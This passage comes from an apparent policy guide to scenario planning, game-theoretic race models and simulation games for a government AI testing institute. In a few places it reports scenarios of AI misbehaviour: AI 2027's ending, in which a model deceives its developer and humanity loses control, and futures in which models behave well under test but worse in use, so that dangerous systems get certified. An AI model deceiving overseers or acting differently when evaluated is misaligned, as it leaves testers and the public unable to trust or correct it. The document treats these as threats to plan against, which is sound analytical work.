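The reasons for excluding pairs are not equally strong. A long lead in a model that anyone can copy is close to a contradiction. The claim that governments wouldn't race during a stall is a political judgement that could be wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent gap with the Soviet Union. A careful team writes down its reason for each exclusion so a critic can argue for putting the pair back.

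Checking pairs of statements will not catch every contradiction. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three: the leading developer is American, it is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and the United States is less than a year ahead of China. The team therefore has to read each remaining future as a whole before using it.

It also has to choose a handful of the 180. Each column of the table is a future that passes the checks, and the three columns differ on every driver. But the right-hand column combines most of the conditions that would make the institute's work difficult, so if the institute failed there, nobody could tell which condition caused the failure. A useful fourth future would copy that column but make the tests reliable. Comparing the two would show how much the institute's success depends on the quality of the tests.

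### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's fifteen million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied a computer-aided version of the method to advanced AI. It defined 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the kind of actor that leads and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations.

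They asked specialists and interested amateurs to rate each condition separately for impact and likelihood, and received 42 usable surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated a fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI's abilities) highest for impact, at 0.88, followed by an AI arms race at 0.86 and AI that seeks influence at 0.84. They rated the United States or Europe developing advanced AI first as the most likely condition, at 0.78. They put the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and in under 20 years at 0.42.

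The researchers then averaged the ratings of two conditions at a time and examined the correlations as a network. It split into two communities, one of slow or widely distributed progress and one of fast, centralised progress. Finally, a clustering algorithm (k-means, which groups similar numbers) sorted the pairs into four groups, which the researchers wrote up as scenarios:

- *Balancing Act*: nations turn inward, AI remains limited, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
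- *Accelerating Change*: technology giants consolidate their power, and advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from networks of simpler agents in the same period.
- *Emergence*: a fast takeoff happens in an Asian state before 2042, in the middle of an arms race.

Some of the counts that Kilian and colleagues report conflict. They state that there are 47 conditions, but their table of ratings lists 46, and the factors they multiply to get 15,116,544 also add up to 46. Those 46 conditions form 981 pairs across different dimensions, but the researchers report clustering 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. Even 47 conditions would form only 1,081 distinct pairs, including pairs within the same dimension, so the clustered data must contain repeats or conditions paired with themselves.

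A more serious problem is that the researchers averaged the likelihoods. Respondents gave artificial general intelligence a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair was assigned 0.53. If these numbers are probabilities, the chance of both happening cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one, so it is at most 0.51. It would be 0.28 if the two were independent and could be as low as 0.06, but the average is the same in every case.

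These numbers are safer to read as ratings of how plausible each condition seemed than as probabilities. The researchers told respondents to judge each condition independently, and the likelihoods of the three possible arrival periods add up to 1.51, even though the periods exclude one another. The ratings are still a useful record of opinion in 2022.

The study also skipped the step that gives morphological analysis its value, which is judging whether two conditions could occur together. Respondents rated each condition separately. The correlations between their ratings show which opinions go together, which is weaker evidence than showing which events do. K-means then grouped pairs with similar scores, but the user chooses the number of groups, so the study did not discover that there are four futures.

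This probably explains why none of the four scenarios describes a fast takeoff at an American company, the future at the centre of *AI 2027*. Respondents rated the impact of leadership by an Asian country much higher than that of leadership by the United States or Europe (0.66 against 0.20), though they rated it less likely. The clustering put high-impact conditions together, and the only fast takeoff in the set happens in Asia.

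### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

A Brussels think tank used a simpler form of the method with more judgement and less computation. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* set out five futures with two endings each:

| Future | What happens | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | People adapt and benefit; or open models fuel a wave of cyberattacks |
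| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and dominate markets | Digital workers drive growth at a cost to labour; or governments can no longer challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident slows development and leads to controls | Licensed development continues; or competition undermines the pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | War over Taiwan; or a long standoff |
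| Take-off | AI automates AI research and progress becomes extremely fast | People lose control; or power spreads among more developers |

The team started with 25 parameters that could change a major decision. To minimize overlap between causes, it then removed those it considered too far upstream, such as a public backlash, or too far downstream, such as job losses. Nine remained: useful agents, automated AI research, safeguards against misuse, a method for aligning very capable AI, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download), an escalating rivalry between the two countries, and a multilateral safety agreement.

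Each parameter has a threshold, so anyone can check later whether it has been met. For example, automated research means that AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, which would put the whole process below the threshold.

The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations and 144 pairs of values. It lists three pairs and one triplet that it set aside as inconsistent, implausible or less relevant. Excluding these would still leave 210 combinations. The team reduced those to about ten narratives by discussion, so its judgement about which futures were alike mattered more than the consistency rules. Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts. In the drafts, the arms race always led to acute conflict,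 but the reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, and the team added it as a second ending.

Some exclusions are open to dispute. The team ruled out futures that combined a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was a multilateral agreement. As defined, however, an American lead of "less than 1 year" includes no lead at all. The rule therefore also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else, which a European government might well want to consider.

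The team also assumed that an arms race would not develop without automated research, because governments would not treat AI as a top security priority. In *AI 2027*, however, China starts to nationalise its AI research when AI is speeding up algorithmic progress at the leading American company by only 50 percent, so two well-informed teams can disagree about what is consistent.

For a testing institute, the most important omission is a future in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The team says it dropped this combination because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because the combination is unlikely. (The labels printed beside the exclusion rule describe the opposite pair, open models with weak safeguards.) If powerful open models lead to large-scale misuse in every scenario that includes them, restricting them will always look worthwhile. A government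 needs the missing future to see what benefits it would lose by restricting these models if the misuse never happened.

The team decided against giving each future a likelihood because it wanted readers to think about all of them. This avoids false precision, but a minister with a limited budget will still wonder which to prepare for first.

### Assumptions and RAND's eight futures

A government can also start with its own plan. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for military planners, a team lists the assumptions that a plan rests on and asks which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime. It writes a future around each failure that would wreck the plan, and chooses signposts, observable signs that the failure is approaching. The institute's planners might write:

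- *Developers will let the institute test models before release.* The signpost is that each new model reaches the institute later than the one before.
- *The tests will find dangerous abilities.* The signpost is a model that behaves worse in ordinary use than it did under test.
- *A bad result can delay a release.* The signpost is a developer that releases a model despite a warning.
- *Engineers will work for public salaries.* The signpost is a growing number of posts that remain vacant for six months.

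A small team can do this in an afternoon, and it deliberately produces only unwelcome futures. But starting with the plan makes it hard to find a better one, and planners may not write down assumptions that seem obvious, such as that the strongest models will come from countries whose governments cooperate. Assumptions can also fail together. Four assumptions can fail in 15 different combinations, only four of which involve a single failure, and one cause, such as a race between developers, could make several fail at once.

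Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, took the approach in the other direction. They described possible outcomes for world politics and identified the assumptions that would lead to each. They crossed two kinds of development with four outcomes:

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
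|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team drafted the futures from published work, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and specialists in world politics, then revised them. It selected futures for their impact rather than their probability, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world.

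In the first future, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies restrict access to chips, and defensive uses of AI keep pace with offensive ones. Pavel and colleagues say this future depends on the United States remaining the leader in research and talent, and on AGI making enough money for private companies to keep investing. Officials can monitor both conditions, which makes the list of assumptions more useful than the story alone.

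The set is awkward for testing policies because the outcomes are built into the futures. If the United States gains by definition, an official cannot use that future to find out whether export controls would help the United States gain. It is better to work backwards from the outcome, asking what would have to happen first and whether the policy would make the outcome more likely. The researchers also acknowledge that the two axes influence each other, since cheaper training makes it harder for one actor to stay ahead.

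The outcomes also reflect an American point of view. The researchers mention a fifth, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else, but treat it as part of the first two. This fifth outcome may matter more to Britain, India or Brazil than which great power gains the advantage. Their governments could use the same method but define their own outcomes.

### One detailed storyline: *AI 2027*

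The fourth approach is to write one future in enough detail to expose its weak points. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI is making the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in mid-2026 China's leaders begin to merge the country's AI research into one national effort. During 2027, OpenBrain's models go from doing most of a research engineer's work to surpassing people at every task.

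The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite signs that its newest model is deceiving it, and humanity loses control and dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to build a model that people can oversee.

The five authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

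A detailed storyline makes planners consider timing, which a grid leaves out. For example, an institute that needs six months to test a model would fall behind if the storyline has a new generation every few months. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the goal that the story's AI develops, and explains that any specific goal would be unlikely.

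The date in the title also caused confusion. It was the authors' mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not their median, the date by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the authors published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, which exaggerated the change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s.

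The blogger titotal criticized the model behind the dates, especially its assumption that progress would be faster than exponential. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, and the authors later replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes "huge weaknesses" even in the replacement's original method, because people disagree about how far the trend will outpace an exponential one, which leads to vastly different predictions. The authors now also use estimates of how much AI speeds up coding and of AI companies' revenue.

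The same update changed the forecasts, which now give the date when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A ministry should not read such a date as a prediction of what will happen, especially if it is itself considering whether to slow development.

Other critics say the debate is too narrow. Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, argues that discussion keeps returning to a few futures with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It has published two alternatives. In one, people gain major benefits from AI tools without building AGI. The other relies on decentralised development with a strong emphasis on defence.

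In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, released a second storyline, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, despite strong political motives for one. An option like this is easy to miss in a single storyline, because the plot moves on once the characters have chosen something else.

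### What each method costs and hides

| Method | Cost | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes | A day or two of discussion | Every driver that is not on an axis |
| Morphological analysis | Hours for five drivers; the Centre for Future Generations took eight months, including the writing and review | The judgements behind exclusions and groupings |
| Varying a plan's assumptions | An afternoon for a small plan; RAND's broader version took 26 interviews | Better plans, and assumptions too familiar to notice |
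| One storyline | About 15 months for *AI 2027* | The points where events could have gone another way |

The methods work well together. The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis to choose its futures, wrote them as year-by-year storylines, and presented them on two axes, pace and concentration. A government with only a month could start with the assumptions behind its plan, use five drivers to look for futures those assumptions left out, and write a detailed storyline only for the future it found hardest to handle.

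### Testing the set

Before using a set of futures, the team should check that they differ on what the decision depends on. A quick way to check is to write down what the government should do in each future. If two futures call for the same action under every option being considered, the team can merge them. RAND's futures differ in which states gain power, which matters to a foreign ministry. A testing institute's decisions depend more on whether it can access models and whether its tests work. The Centre for Future Generations' parameters are closer to what the institute needs, since they include open-weight models and safeguards, but none of the nine covers access to models that developers keep to themselves.

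Each future must also be consistent over time, because conditions that fit together in 2031 may still be impossible to reach from today. A binding agreement among 20 countries takes years to negotiate, so a future with one in place next spring needs an explanation. Even a one-page timeline will expose most such problems.

At least one future should be unwelcome to the people who commissioned the work. The institute's supporters should consider one in which models learn to behave well during tests, so that the institute certifies a dangerous system as safe, and another in which private evaluators do the job just as well at less cost. A disaster that the institute could have prevented doesn't meet this requirement, because it supports their case.

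Finally, the team should check the set against recent events. In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations' slow scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026 as shortages of data and investment keep companies from training larger models. Coding agents did become routine, as the scenario anticipated. But the Hindustan Times reported that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis that November with help from the company's model Claude, and the AI Futures Project put recent growth in Anthropic's annualised revenue at about tenfold a year. Three of Kilian and colleagues' four scenarios place advanced AI after 2042. Portfolio reported that 2042 was the median date researchers gave in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey for machines that outperform people at every task.

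*AI 2027* has held up better, though unevenly. A self-assessment in August 2026 estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. The story's account of early 2026, which centred on automated coding, was close. Its account of the middle of the year was less accurate. China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects, and the leading developers' security was weaker than in the story. A team using the storyline should therefore delay its dates somewhat and treat China's national effort as an open question.

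A type of future can still be possible after one scenario of that type gets its dates wrong. AI progress could still stall, for example, and a government that dropped every slow future would be unprepared if it did. The team should write a new slow scenario that starts from what AI could do at the end of 2026 and gives the stall a different cause, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips.

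## Simulating the interactions with computer models

A written scenario can describe rival developers cutting their testing, and distrust growing as a result, without explaining why either would happen. A simulation needs rules that produce those events, such as how much a developer gains by finishing first, how it reacts when a rival speeds up, and who suffers if something goes wrong. Modellers can change these rules between runs to see which ones determine the result.

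The simplest models of an AI race take only a few lines of algebra to solve, without a computer. They are a good place to start because a reader can check every step.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety therefore lowers a team's score, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster.

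A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so the team gains 0.0067 × s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.75, so the chance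 of disaster is 25 percent. For n teams, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team learns its own capability, the equilibrium level of safety in this example becomes half the team's capability. Only a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 still chooses 0.75, and every other team takes more risk than before. A weak team is unlikely to win, so the danger it would cause by winning hardly affects its choice. Stronger teams use part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. The winner's capability averages 1, its safety averages 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

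If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The average chance of disaster over all possible leads is 52 percent. The table shows the results of the same formulas for three variations.

| Case | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
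| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Skill counts for more (µ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but no government could bring it about. A testing institute can, however, decide whether to publish its results. Publishing would move developers from the third column to the fourth, which doubles the danger when skill matters more and slightly reduces it when enmity is low. The model includes nobody who could use a bad result to stop a release, so it leaves out the main reason to publish.

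### Two countries and RAND's payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

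A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and receive 6 each, when holding back would have given them 7 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 2, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and a credible way to verify restraint could then be enough to keep both countries at the slower pace.

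In both cases a country accelerates if its rival does, because it loses c either way and so the danger doesn't affect its choice. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that could change their result. If the second country did add danger, with a further loss of more than 1.2, its best response to an accelerating rival would be to hold back.

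A similar cancellation produces the main result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) summarises it, the leader and the follower expect the same loss from a misaligned AI, so the size of that loss doesn't affect when they start racing. Large losses therefore create a "suicide region" in which both sides race even though the expected value is negative. The proposed remedy is a voluntary fund, financed from the race's own surplus, that speeds up safety research. The original model treats the speed of that research as fixed and the two players as identical, so it cannot show what happens when one side invests more in safety than the other.

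Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, where p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, restraint is stable in the example with c = 1 when the slower pace earns at least 0.2 × (1 − p)/p more per round than accelerating alone. The required difference is 0.2 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.9, so cooperation is harder when both sides believe AGI is close. If countries can also punish a rival for breaking an agreement, they need to know what it is doing, so information that was dangerous in the one-off race becomes useful.

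In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gives the countries more hostile options. He begins with the United States and China in a one-off game where cooperation would bring the most growth but both choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND papers differ on repeated play, which can support restraint in the first but increases instability in the second. Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion than either, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

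### Developers who copy each other

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players copy whoever is doing better, since real companies don't solve for an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Each developer always acts safely, always acts unsafely, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but lose all their earnings with probability p.

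When the prize is close, it matters much more than day-to-day income. If the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe developer's race, the payoffs per round are roughly these:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe developers split the prize on average. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and finishes in two thirds of the time, which gives the 150 in the table. With p at 60 percent, the bottom row becomes 60 and 30. A developer then earns more by being unsafe, whichever type of opponent it faces, though everyone would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe.

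At each step, a randomly chosen developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other developer earns and β sets how strongly that difference affects copying. With β at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time, and one that earns 10 less about 27 percent of the time. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the population spends in each state.

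When p is above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would be better off safe, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and also earns more on average, so Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would reduce welfare. The middle range widens with more competitors. If the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more and safe developers do well, sometimes so well that encouraging more risk would increase welfare in the model.

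A government should not take the 33 percent threshold literally, because welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff. An unsafe developer loses its earnings in a disaster. An extension of the model spreads the damage among the racing developers, but it still doesn't include a payoff for the public. The threshold might suit a product that could fail commercially, but not an AI system that can help design a pathogen.

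Later models add regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe development suppresses useful innovation where risk is low. Punishing only developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe avoids this and still reduces unsafe behaviour where that behaviour is harmful.

Regulators have interests too. *Trust AI Regulation* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, even if the regulators don't enforce the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so they stop enforcing the rules, however severe the penalty for developers.

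Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This helps up to a point, but in their payoff formula the reward shrinks as more developers comply, because there are fewer to catch. A testing institute whose budget depended on how many models it failed would have the same problem. In the second, users refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. The regulator's income then depends on its record even if every developer complies, so enforcement can last if it isn't too expensive.

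*Trust or Check?* models what happens when checking on developers has a cost for users. In one set of runs, the penalty for unsafe development was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When the cost of checking was low, developers became safe anyway, because users dropped those who weren't. At a moderate cost, users grew complacent, developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again, in a repeating cycle that a planner looking only at the final outcome would miss. At a high cost, most users gave up on AI and developers remained unsafe.

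These models treat all developers alike and let any of them interact with any other. A fuller agent-based model can give each developer its own resources, rules and contacts. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) notes that, in recent work, language models can make the agents' decisions. Every detail added to a model needs a parameter value, which often nobody has measured.

### Stocks, delays and chance

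System dynamics models quantify stocks (what accumulates) and flows (how fast it changes), so they can show the effect of delays that a causal loop diagram leaves out. Suppose a testing institute has 40 trained evaluators and loses a quarter of them each year. It hires ten people a year, who each need a year's training. If it doubles its hiring, it will still have 40 trained evaluators after one year, because only the ten recruits from the year before will be ready. It will have about 63 after four years and will approach 80 in the long run.

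*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines three stocks (computing power, AI capability and safety knowledge) with a contest between AI companies. It covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research to the level that is best for the companies jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent.

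The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 69 months and the 4 percent are results. Computing power doubles every six months, so slowing down requires a drastic cut in the share used for research. Halving that share extends 18 months only to about 22. By Gan's formula, reaching 69 months means cutting the share from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent, which would almost halt research at first.

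Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from accelerating as it would without the accord. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 percent. If every company immediately published its findings, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't get their research. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, is incomplete and helps foreign rivals.

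Monte Carlo sampling handles uncertain inputs by running a model many times with values drawn at random from a range. In the testing loop from the section on mapping, each point of competitive pressure cut testing by two weeks, and each lost week added 0.3 points of pressure, so one point eventually grew to 2.5. If the first figure could be anywhere from 1 to 3 and the second anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, pressure grows without limit in about 12 percent of runs, a possibility that does not show up when the model is run only with the central estimates. But the 12 percent is a probability only if every value in those ranges is equally likely, which nobody can establish under deep uncertainty.

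### Finding where a policy fails

Exploratory modelling therefore uses the runs to find out where a policy fails, without claiming to know how often it will. Lempert (2002), in *A new decision sciences for complex systems*, proposed comparing policies over large collections of computer experiments in such conditions. Here is how a team could apply the idea to the testing loop:

1. Fix the policy. The institute requires one extra week of tests for every point of competitive pressure.
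2. Give each uncertain input a range. The two inputs above keep theirs, and the initial rise in pressure can be anything from 1 to 10 points.
3. Run the model for 10,000 combinations spread across the ranges.
4. Define failure and mark the runs that meet the definition. Here, the policy fails if the loop more than doubles the initial rise in pressure. It does so in about 1,900 runs.
5. Look for conditions that the failures share.

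The last step is scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in a 2010 paper, *Thinking inside the box*. A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. The result is a "box", a short list of limits on the inputs.

In the example, one such box contains the runs where each point of pressure removes at least 2.2 weeks of testing and each lost week adds at least 0.3 points of pressure. About 1,700 of the roughly 2,000 runs in this box fail, so its density, the share of its runs that fail, is 85 percent. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 88 percent. Raising the limits to 2.4 weeks and 0.35 points increases density to almost 100 percent but reduces coverage to 59 percent. Neither box limits the size of the initial rise,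 because it makes no difference to whether a run fails, so the team can stop arguing about it.

Analysts can then turn the box into a written scenario in which developers respond to competition by cutting testing sharply and their rivals react strongly. Unlike with a two-axis grid, analysts choose the important drivers after the runs, by finding the ones that make the policy fail. The same runs can later help a government choose between policies.

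Boxes from larger models are harder to interpret. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* follows Bryant and Lempert's original study, with 882 runs and 89 cases of interest. The first box contains only cases of interest, but it captures just 45 of the 89 and needs limits on six inputs, which is more conditions than most ministers would remember.

Modellers can also vary the model itself. In *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt studied the copper market with two models, one that built up demand from individual uses and another that estimated it from the top down. They ran both across wide ranges of inputs and looked for the conditions that led to undesirable developments. Uncertain Futures' overview of the method, *Scenario discovery*, lists applications to climate policy and water management. Planners in those fields can draw on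 records of rainfall and river flow, while a team modelling an AI race must invent many of its input ranges.

### If the payoffs are invented

Computer models of AI competition may need values for things nobody has measured, such as the enmity between AI companies or what AGI would be worth to the first country to build it. The usual defence of such models is that they test reasoning and don't predict. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes this case for simulation in AI governance, arguing that its value lies in revealing unintended consequences and adaptive responses.

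The defence works well against claims that a conclusion must follow. For example, Abraham and colleagues refute the argument that no sensible country would race if an AI disaster would harm everyone. They need only a single set of invented payoffs, because a counterexample only has to be possible. But a government that adopts a policy because it worked in the model, or quotes 69 months as the length of a safe takeoff, is assuming that the real world resembles the model. It then needs evidence for the payoffs, or at least a demonstration that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

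Sensitivity analysis shows whether a model's conclusion survives when its assumptions change. In Gan's model, the contest between companies accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but only 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. The model assumes that companies racing at full speed put half their computing power into research, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest to match. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that share. Gan points out that the model then fails to fit the assumed speed, which isn't evidence that companies would stop racing.

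The benefit of slowing down in Gan's model depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates. Each year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Without any accumulation, a slower takeoff would only mean more time living with dangerous systems, and a faster one would be safer under the same equations. Using the model to argue for a slowdown therefore requires evidence that safety research makes progress over time.

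Changing one input at a time can miss failures that occur only when two inputs change together. In the testing loop, the institute's one-week rule still works if each point of pressure removes 2.6 weeks of testing instead of 2, or if each lost week adds 0.4 points of pressure instead of 0.3. If both change, the rule fails and the initial rise in pressure almost triples.

No range of numbers covers assumptions about who is in the model and what they can do. To test those, a government has to compare models with different structures:

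| Model | Players | Their choice | Who bears the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | How much safety | All teams |
| Han and colleagues | A population of developers | Safe, unsafe or copy the opponent | The unsafe developer; all racers in an extension |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | Baseline or accelerated | Both countries, if either accelerates |
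| Root | The United States and China | Cooperation or sabotage | Shared risks, added in the last version |
| Gan | Three companies in the main case | Share of computing power for research | All companies |

Agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some assumptions. Most, for instance, attach a special reward to arriving first, whereas *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that several advanced AI systems might coexist. A government commissioning a model should ask the modellers to find the most plausible assumptions that would reverse their recommendation. If officials can't rule those assumptions out, the government should gather evidence on them before acting.

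## Designing and running a game

A modeller has to write a rule for how a developer reacts when a rival speeds up. In a game, the person playing the developer decides instead. But the designer still chooses who else plays, what the players know, what they may do and what happens as a result, and a careless choice can determine the outcome before play begins. The testing institute's Friday-night crisis, over a dangerous model due for release on Monday, could become four different games, depending on what the sponsor wants to learn.

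### What the game is for

In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer trained at RAND, distinguished four purposes for games that inform policy. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. The first is to explore a system by drawing out how experts think a problem works and may develop. The second is to vary the conditions and see how decisions change. The third is to look for new options, and the fourth is to evaluate the players' choices against a standard.

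| Purpose | A question for the institute | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explore a system | Who gets involved when a test finds a danger, and how do they affect one another? | Experts who know different parts of the problem, loose rules, and notes on where they disagree about causes |
| Vary the conditions | Does a legal right to delay a release change what the director does? | At least two plays that differ only in that right, with similar players |
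| Find new options | What could the director do besides approving or blocking the release? | No menu of actions, some players from outside the field, and a facilitator who can cope with surprises |
| Evaluate choices | Does the draft emergency plan lead officials to act in time? | Fixed rules, and a standard written before play, such as a decision within six hours |

One game can rarely serve all four. The fixed rules that make two plays comparable also stop players from trying something nobody had thought of. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, reusing an old design may do no harm when the main aim is to educate players, but a game meant to produce new ideas will produce fewer of them.

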